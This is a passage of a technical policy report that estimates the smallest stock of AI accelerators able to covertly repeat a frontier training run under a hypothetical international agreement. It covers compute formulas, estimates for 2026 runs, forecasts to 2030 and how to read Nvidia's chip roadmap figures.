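# Accelerator roadmaps to 2030 and the smallest chip stock that could covertly repeat a frontier training run

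## What the minimum stock is and how it is calculated

The minimum stock is the smallest number of AI chips of a given type that could complete a given training run within a given time. If governments agreed to limit AI training, inspectors would count and monitor the chips that each country declared. They would also need to estimate how many undeclared top chips would be enough to repeat a frontier run (the training run behind one of the most capable models of its time) before anyone could respond. They would use this minimum stock to plan how thorough the search for hidden chips has to be.

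### What a training run consumes

The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI work. A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers together. An accelerator performs a huge number of the required multiplications and additions at once. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and so faster to process.

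A frontier model is far too big for one chip, so developers split its parameters across many accelerators. These chips have to exchange results after every small adjustment to the parameters, and therefore need fast links as well as fast arithmetic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical plan for verifying rules on training, described runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

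Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which developers pass a large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model uses all its parameters on every token, pretraining takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP.

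Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Failed attempts use compute too. This stage used to be small. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training (everything after pretraining).

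Governments worry about what a model can do. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research describes training compute as a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence.) The case for the proxy is mostly practical. An outsider can estimate compute from the hardware, before the model exists and without seeing trade secrets, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Erben and colleagues also cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs correlated with better text prediction. The link is much weaker for any single task, and it has loosened since developers began building reasoning models, which do more of their computing while answering.

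### The formula

Suppose a chip has a peak speed of P FLOP/s. No training run keeps it at that peak, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for its neighbours. The share of the peak that turns into useful work is the utilization, u. One chip therefore delivers P × u useful operations a second, and P × u × T over T seconds. A stock of N chips delivers N times as much, and to finish a run of C FLOP that total must reach C. The smallest sufficient number is then:

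**N = C / (P × u × T)**

P is the dense peak, which excludes the extra speed that some makers advertise for chips that skip zeros. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives developers the same relation, solved for C, as one way to estimate the compute they have used. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in the result and, for a stock of mixed chips, uses a weighted average of the peaks.

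A small example shows the sizes involved. Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and well below the largest runs of 2026. Use H100s at their 16-bit peak, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Assume 50% utilization, as the Commission does in its own worked examples, and allow 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip then delivers 1.28 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the run needs about 7,800 chips. Other assumptions give very different answers for the same run:

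| Number format | Utilization | Time allowed | H100s needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50% | 30 days | 7,800 |
| 16-bit | 30% | 30 days | 13,000 |
| 16-bit | 50% | 90 days | 2,600 |
| 8-bit | 50% | 30 days | 3,900 |
| 16-bit | 100% | 1 year | 320 |

The bottom row is close to what Shavit assumed. He divided the size of the run by what one chip can do in a year at full speed, deliberately ignoring all losses, and found that 314 H100s could complete a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. This is a cautious estimate for a verifier, since it understates the number of chips needed. Both 320 and 7,800 are correct under their own assumptions, so a minimum stock is almost meaningless unless its time and utilization are also given.

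Verifiers can influence T more than any other term. T runs from the start of training until somebody stops it, so it includes the time needed to notice the run, agree on what the evidence means and act on it. Faster detection shortens T and raises the number of chips a violator would need.

The formula can also be used to calculate the largest run that a given number of hidden chips could complete. If inspectors miss 1,000 H100s for 30 days, then at 50% utilization and 16-bit precision those chips can complete a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shavit made the general point that chips already sold, if governments can't find them, limit how small a run any monitoring system can hope to detect.

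### Two ways to count an H100-equivalent

Hidden stocks could contain many types of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which has two definitions. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. By this measure, one GB200, an Nvidia chip of the following generation, is 2.53 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion FLOP/s, is about 0.66. In the draft agreement described below, MIRI researchers define the unit by the H100's peak 16-bit speed, which they round to 990 trillion FLOP/s.

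The 16-bit and 8-bit rules give the same H100e count for any chip that, like the H100, doubles its speed when it drops from 16 bits to 8. For other chips, the counts differ. Some older accelerators gain no speed from 8-bit numbers, so 1,000 of them, each with 990 trillion FLOP/s in either format, would be 1,000 H100e by the 16-bit rule and 500 by the 8-bit rule. A future chip could easily more than double its speed in 8-bit. A thousand chips with 3,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and 9,000 trillion in 8-bit would be about 3,000 H100e by the 16-bit rule and 4,500 by the 8-bit rule. From here on, H100e means the 8-bit unit unless marked otherwise.

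Utilization also depends on which number format's peak it is measured against. An H100 that does 495 trillion useful operations a second is at 50% of its 16-bit peak but only 25% of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the percentage from one format by the peak from the other gives a throughput that is wrong by a factor of two.

### The limits in one draft agreement

The fullest proposal for an agreement of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's technical governance team. It drafts treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. A separate ban on post-training above 10²³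 FLOP is aimed at existing models. The weights (parameters) of many of these models are already public and cannot be recalled, but the drafters think it feasible to stop people from making large modifications to them.

Under the hardware rule, countries would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100e, by the 16-bit definition, into a declared facility open to inspection. They would also have to hand over a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold. It is still low for the industry, since a single rack of 72 GB200 chips comes to about 180 H100e.

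Scher and colleagues chose 16 by way of the formula. At 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore get to the bottom of the supervised range in a week, but would find the banned range impractical. (The drafters define their unit in 16-bit and do this sum in 8-bit. In 16-bit the times would double.)

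The drafters acknowledge that all these numbers are first guesses. They deliberately set them well below the frontier to leave room for training methods to improve. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit. Breaking the agreement therefore takes fewer chips than repeating a frontier run. In 30 days, with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, about 390 H100s would exceed the 10²⁴ limit, while the 10²⁵ run in the example would need 3,900. A search that finds only stocks of the larger size would protect against the worst breach but miss lesser ones.

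### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar figure since the late 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the "possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Both amounts include an allowance for losses in processing, much as u allows for losses in training.

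The agency separately estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, and spent reactor fuel in one to three months. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists these goals as one month for unirradiated material directly usable in a weapon, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or other conversion.

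Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that a bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity, though people often take it for the minimum, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which is a political matter because its budget is chronically short. Cochran, who is harsher, reports that his own organisation earlier proposed cutting the quantities for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight. He also points out that a one-month detection goal makes little sense for metal that can become a weapon component in ten days, and he thinks even prompt detection would leave too little time for diplomacy. A minimum stock of chips would be open to the same pressures. Once inspection budgets depend on it, somebody will want it to be larger, and a T chosen for the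 inspectors' convenience may be longer than the training run it should interrupt.

The comparison with plutonium fails in other ways. Half as many chips can finish the same run in twice the time, whereas waiting longer cannot make up for a shortage of plutonium. The minimum number of chips therefore depends on the deadline. Training also has no critical mass, since a run that stops at 90% of its planned compute still produces a working model, probably not much worse. The chips can be reused for another run, and anyone who has the finished model's file can copy it. The most awkward difference for inspectors is that the number of chips needed for a given run falls with each faster generation of hardware, while the physics of plutonium does not change.

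### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How fast the number falls depends on what the hidden chips are supposed to achieve.

*Repeating a fixed run* means doing the same amount of arithmetic again. C stays at its 2026 value, and the minimum stock shrinks only if chips get faster or utilization improves. This is the most clearly defined version of the problem because every term describes a known run or a machine.

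*Reaching a fixed capability* means building a model as able as the 2026 one by whatever method is best at the time. C then shrinks as well, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, the 7,800 H100s in the example would become 2,600 after one year, even if the chips did not change. This is why their draft restricts research on training methods as well as hardware. This version of the calculation is the closest to what a government fears, but it is also much harder to estimate.

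*Matching the frontier of 2030* requires a larger C if developers keep scaling up. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2018 and 2024, and four more years at the lower rate would multiply the compute for a frontier run by 256. Shavit concluded optimistically that, with such growth, runs near the frontier should stay easy to detect even as runs of a fixed capability become undetectable. But if an agreement had stopped developers from scaling up, the lawful frontier in 2030 might still be roughly that of 2026, and a violator could match it by repeating a 2026 run.

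## Choosing the training run to be reproduced

The formula requires a value for C, but for the largest models of 2026, nobody outside the companies that trained them knows it. Outsiders have to estimate it from what developers and their suppliers reveal about chips, electricity and money. The minimum stock is proportional to C, so overestimating C by a factor of two doubles the calculated stock.

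### Two ways to estimate a run

One method starts from the hardware and solves the formula for C, so that C = chips × peak speed × utilization × time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a good example because its details leaked. Data quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit. In 95 days at full speed, 25,000 of them would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30–50% utilization, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its model database. The total should therefore be between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

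The other method counts operations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters, meaning the ones each token passes through. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times too large.

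Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the numbers, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilization. Estimates it labels "confident" should, with 90% probability, be within a factor of 3 of the truth, those labeled "likely" within a factor of 10, and those labeled "speculative" within a factor of about 31.

For closed models, both methods have too little data to work with. OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts and details of its training data with GPT-4, and its main competitors are now about as secretive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says the group has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. In Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have no estimate of training compute. Claude Opus 4 has an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it rests largely on the argument that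 Opus is bigger than Anthropic's Sonnet and so probably took more compute.

When its other methods fail, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would explain the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this on models left out of the fit, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which include practically every frontier model of 2026, because the extra compute they use when answering distorts the comparison.

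### The candidates

The best-documented candidate is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI and Musk have said enough about their hardware for outsiders to estimate the run's compute, so Grok 4 may top the list partly because its competitors reveal less.

Electricity is the most useful clue to the training compute of 2026 models. Suppose that in late 2025 a leading company used computing equipment drawing 300 megawatts (MW) for one pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the servers and networking, so 300 MW supports about 200,000 of them. Running 8-bit arithmetic (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, rounded) at 40% utilization for three months, they would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same power would run roughly 340,000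 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A 300 MW allocation would not have been realistic a year earlier. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer in 2025 that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. He thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible" for a company that also has to serve customers and run experiments. He expected no such run before 2027.

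But the companies' stocks of chips grew very quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, four times as much as a year before, and that Anthropic had 1.19 million. A run on 200,000 H100s would have taken 11% of OpenAI's capacity or 17% of Anthropic's, which seems manageable.

There is newer evidence for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate campus in Texas, in the largest training run of its history, according to 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a launch notice on a Chinese financial news site. ずんこ。 (2026), in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*, writing for a Japanese games site, identifies the GPUs as Nvidia's. The launch notice gives no duration, number format or utilization, so the run could have been any of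 several sizes. If the chips were GB200s, which is likely at that site, 100,000 of them would have done the following:

| Duration | Utilization | Number format | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30% | 8-bit | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 40% | 16-bit | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 40% | 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 120 days | 40% | 8-bit | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, the run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP after 58 days and reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ after 75. Astra therefore probably crossed the 10²⁷ threshold, which You had expected nobody to reach before 2027. This calculation also supports the estimate from electricity, and it is a fairly independent check because it starts from a reported number of chips.

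The training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models is harder to estimate. Much of the company's hardware is at an Amazon campus in Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A third of those chips, running at 30% utilization for three months, would have done about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half of them, at 40% utilization for the same period, would have done about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Public information doesn't narrow the range much further.

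The weakest assumption is that developers pretrain in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's next generation of chips favours 8-bit over 16-bit far more strongly than earlier ones did, which suggests that its largest customers want to pretrain in 8-bit. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained that way. However, Epoch's researchers reviewed the models of two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found only one model whose developer reported 8-bit training. If the leading American companies still pretrained their 2026 models in 16-bit, the estimate from 300 MW of H100s drops to about 6 × 10²⁶, not far above Grok 4.

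Estimating the size of the resulting model gives a rough check on whether a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is realistic. If developers use about 120 training tokens per active parameter, a plausible ratio for a mixture of experts that activates an eighth of its parameters, the run would train a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on 160 trillion tokens. The model would have around 10 trillion parameters in total. This is very large but fits in the memory of one or two racks of Nvidia's current chips, so a company could serve it to customers.

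### How much is reinforcement learning

These estimates cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute, and its share of the total has risen fast. Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Researchers then found ways to gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute.

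Epoch uses this to explain why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. OpenAI could therefore build a better model with less pretraining.

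OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model the size of GPT-4.5. But a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks, and good tasks take time to build. Anthropic's models were meanwhile beating OpenAI's at programming, and OpenAI chose not to wait. A newer, better model therefore does not always come from a larger training run, and inferring C from a capability ranking would be a mistake.

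Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the dip, which fits the description of Astra as OpenAI's largest run. It reasoned that post-training would soon stop providing gains for little compute. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight. From then on, tripling post-training would take nearly as much compute as tripling both.

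Outsiders do not know how the 2026 models' training compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 20% for R1 is one of the few firm figures for reinforcement learning, and given Epoch's argument, a share close to half is quite possible. With 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, the whole run would come to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if reinforcement learning made up a fifth of it, and 2.6 × 10²⁷ if it made up half.

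Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of chip time than of operations, because the model spends most of this stage generating attempts one token at a time, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining on the chips available in China. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in their main text but only 1–10% in their appendix. If a developer gets 40% utilization in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, a reinforcement learning stage with a fifth of the operations takes half of the chip time.

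### What the final run leaves out

A developer uses far more compute than the final run requires. Before that run, the company tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic training data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute spending went to final runs at three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from the companies' IPO filings. They then estimated the cost of each released model from its FLOP, a range of utilizations, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

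| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share to about 12%, which is a slight underestimate because the total still includes spending on video research. The shares are also based on spending. Final runs would probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP, because chips used for experiments sit idle more often than chips in a final run.

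If OpenAI's ratio still holds, developing a model like Astra from scratch takes roughly ten times the chip time of its final run. Someone repeating the run would need much less, because, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. They found little evidence for or against this effect in their data, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax, a follower, spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai, also a follower, spends only a slightly larger share.

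The right choice for C depends mainly on who is repeating the run. A company that trained a frontier model in 2026 would still have its code, settings and data, and could start almost at once. A newcomer would have to rediscover much of this and would waste runs doing so. An inspector estimating the smallest dangerous stock has to plan for the experienced company, and should therefore use the final run for C. For anyone else, that figure is a lower bound and may be several times too low.

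Synthetic data makes it harder to decide which compute belongs to a training run. Epoch asks whether the compute a large model uses to write training text for a smaller one should count towards the smaller model's training compute. For a repetition, it can be left out if the text still exists, since copying a file takes practically no compute. If the text is gone, the violator has to generate it again, which increases C.

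The division of compute allows another check on the figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, by Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. If a tenth of the research half of its 1.74 million H100e went to final runs, as in 2024, that would be 87,000 H100e. Over a full year at 40% utilization in 8-bit, those chips would supply about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for all the company's final runs combined. That is enough for one flagship of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and some smaller models. The check is crude, since the tenth is a share of 2024 spending and OpenAI's stock kept growing through 2026, but a flagship of 10²⁸ FLOP would have been very hard to fit.

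### The frontier in 2030

For a violator who wants to match the frontier of 2030, forecasts of C differ by a factor of eight.

The higher forecast assumes that training compute for frontier language models will keep growing at its recent rate. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that this compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Four more years of fivefold growth would multiply 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 625, to about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

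The lower forecast bases the size of each year's run on the electricity likely to be available. It assumes that a leading company controls about 10 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment at the end of 2027, 17 GW at the end of 2028, 28 GW at the end of 2029, and 40 GW at the end of 2030. The 2027 figure is reasonable, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. The lower forecast also assumes that the company uses a quarter to a third of its equipment for one pretraining run from 2028, that every run lasts three months at 40% utilization, and that chips improve with each generation.

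| Year of model | Power for the run | Compute from available power (FLOP) | Compute at 5× a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 8.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10³⁰ |

The forecasts nearly agree for 2027 and are still close for 2028. After that, the power-based forecast is lower, with growth averaging about threefold a year from 2026 to 2030.

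Part of the difference comes from the length of runs. Epoch AI calculates that longer training supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Beyond about nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods, and frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* removes the effect of longer runs by calculating how much compute each developer's cluster could have delivered in exactly one year. Measured this way, growth was 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, and the two trends meet around March 2029. Developers would need runs longer than a year to stay on the faster trend after that date. The slower rate is very close to that of the power-based forecast, which holds the length of runs constant.

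The other part is the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them, which they can do only while other users hold most of the world's chips. Epoch AI considers a case where the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. From then on, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. That possibility is the best reason not to dismiss the higher forecast.

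Other estimates based on physical limits are closer to the lower one. An earlier Epoch AI study found that campuses of 1 to 5 GW, which companies were discussing for 2030, would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 GW of GB200s, at 30% utilization, would complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Seven gigawatts of the faster chips due by 2030 could plausibly do twice as much in the same time.

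Data could limit developers even if power does not. A very sparse model, one that activates a thirtieth of its parameters, might ideally be trained on 240 tokens per active parameter. At 10²⁹ FLOP, that would require about 2,000 trillion tokens. If developers have only about 200 trillion distinct tokens, they would have to repeat data or build a larger model than is ideal, and either would make the extra compute less valuable.

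### The values for C

This growth does not change the compute needed to repeat a 2026 run. The rest of this report uses a central value of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The reported number of chips behind GPT-6 Astra matches this value closely enough that there is no good reason to change it, although the largest 2026 run could have used twice as much compute once reinforcement learning is included. Companies may also have trained larger, unreleased models.

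The low case is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4. It covers the possibility that developers pretrained in 16-bit or used fewer chips than 300 MW could power. It is also harder for inspectors, because a smaller run needs fewer hidden chips. Finishing in 30 days with the H100s of the earlier example, running in 8-bit at 50% utilization, would take about 507,000 chips in the central case and 195,000 in the low one. Both numbers ignore the difficulty of compressing a three-month run into one month, and better training methods may let a violator reach the same abilities with a smaller C. Both stocks are very large compared with what a country could hide today, but the chips of 2030 will be much faster than the H100, so fewer would be needed.

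## Reading chip makers' roadmaps for training throughput

How many fewer depends on P, the dense peak speed of one chip. Nvidia publishes its plans two or three years ahead so that customers can arrange land, power and cooling in time, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). The current plans reach 2028. The headline number is usually the speed of a whole rack running finished models at the lowest available precision, but the formula needs the dense training speed of one package, the unit that buyers count as one chip. A package can hold several compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Speeds below are in petaFLOP/s (a thousand trillion FLOP/s), so the H100's 8-bit peak is 1.98.

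### From a headline to a usable number

Sparsity causes many of the mistakes. Recent Nvidia chips can skip two out of every four numbers in a table of parameters if those two are zero, which doubles the theoretical peak speed. Engineers can prune a finished model to fit this pattern, but a normal training run needs all its parameters and gains nothing. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 3.96 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit and 1.98 in 16-bit, both with sparsity. The dense speeds, meaning those without sparsity, are half as high. The figure 1.98 is therefore both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed, and anyone who copies it without its label can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

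Announcements also mix training and inference (running a finished model) speeds. Inference tolerates lower numerical precision, so chip makers often advertise inference speeds in FP4, a 4-bit format. Most large training runs have used BF16, a 16-bit format, or more recently FP8, an 8-bit one. Until someone shows whether FP4 works for frontier training, FP4 speeds should stay in a separate column from BF16 and FP8 speeds.

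Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, shows how much these distinctions matter. At the launch in January 2026, Nvidia advertised 50 petaFLOP/s per package for FP4 inference and 35 for FP4 training. It described these as 5 and 3.5 times the speed of Blackwell, the generation before, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported. On its product page for the rack, which holds 72 Rubin packages, Nvidia confirms both figures and adds the two that matter more for past training methods:

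| Nvidia's label | Rack of 72 (petaFLOP/s) | One Rubin package (petaFLOP/s) | Dense or sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 inference | 3,600 | 50 | Sparse |
| FP4 training | 2,520 | 35 | Dense |
| FP8 training | 1,260 | 17.5 | Dense |
| BF16 | 288 | 4 | Dense |

The central value for the 2026 reference run is based on 8-bit training, so the right P for Rubin is 17.5 petaFLOP/s, about a third of the headline figure. At that rate, one Rubin package equals 8.8 H100e.

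Halving the headline figure gives the right dense throughput for the H100, but for Rubin it would have given 25 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4. That is too low, because Rubin's sparse figure is only 1.43 times its dense one. Using the row that the maker labels dense is safer than applying a rule of thumb. Outsiders can still get close without that row. In *Another Giant Leap*, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put Rubin at 33.3 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4, within 5% of the figure Nvidia now publishes.

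The BF16 row stands out because Rubin becomes 4.4 times as fast when it drops from 16 bits to 8, while the H100's speed only doubles. In the 16-bit unit of MIRI's draft agreement, a Rubin package counts as only 4.0 H100e. The draft's limit of 16 would let an owner keep three Rubins outside declared facilities, which together have the 8-bit speed of 27 H100s. With an 8-bit unit, the same limit would allow one. A treaty that kept the 16-bit unit would allow steadily more 8-bit computing power outside declared facilities as chip makers focus on lower precision.

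Rubin also needs more electricity than its predecessors. Nvidia plans for 40,000 packages in a 100-megawatt data center, or 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking. Epoch AI's comparable figure for the H100 is about 1.45 kilowatts. For the same power, Rubin does about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100.

### What the rack names count

Nvidia often publishes speeds only for a whole rack, so the reader has to divide by the number of packages to get the speed of one. The number in a rack's name is an unreliable guide to that count, because Nvidia has twice changed what it refers to. NVL72 originally meant 72 packages. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "Blackwell was named wrong" because each package contains two dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) describes the new scheme, which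 counts dies and would make the coming Rubin rack NVL144. By January 2026 Nvidia was calling the same rack NVL72 again. Lockwood's *GTC 2026 recap* (2026) notes that Nvidia made the change without comment.

| Name | Used in | Counts | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 2024 onwards | Packages | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | Dies | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | Packages | 72 | 144 |
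| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | Dies | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 2026 | Packages | 144 | 576 as announced |
| NVL576 (eight linked racks) | 2026 | Packages | 576 | At least 1,152 |

NVL144 has therefore referred to two different racks, one with twice as many packages as the other, and NVL576 has meant both a single rack and a group of eight racks. These names confuse even specialists. In its 2025 article, Tom's Hardware divided the Rubin Ultra rack's memory bandwidth by 576, got 8 terabytes a second, and wondered why a newer GPU would have less bandwidth than its predecessor. Dividing by the 144 packages gives 32 terabytes a second, the figure The Next Platform lists.

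The same article gives the FP4 speed of a Rubin rack as 3.6 petaFLOP/s when it should be 3.6 exaFLOP/s, a thousand times higher. Dividing the article's figure by the rack's 72 packages exposes the error, because each Rubin would be much slower than an H100. The article also calls the 3.6 figure dense, while Nvidia now marks it as sparse. The article's 3.3-fold improvement over the previous rack therefore compares a sparse FP4 speed with a dense one. Using dense figures for both racks, the gain is 2.3-fold.

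### The chips on the roadmaps

The table below gives dense speeds per package, in petaFLOP/s. "Shipped" means customers have received the chip, and "announced" means the maker has described it. Figures marked "inferred" come from a related chip or a press report.

| Chip | Release | Compute dies | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | Shipped |
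| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | Late 2024 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | Shipped |
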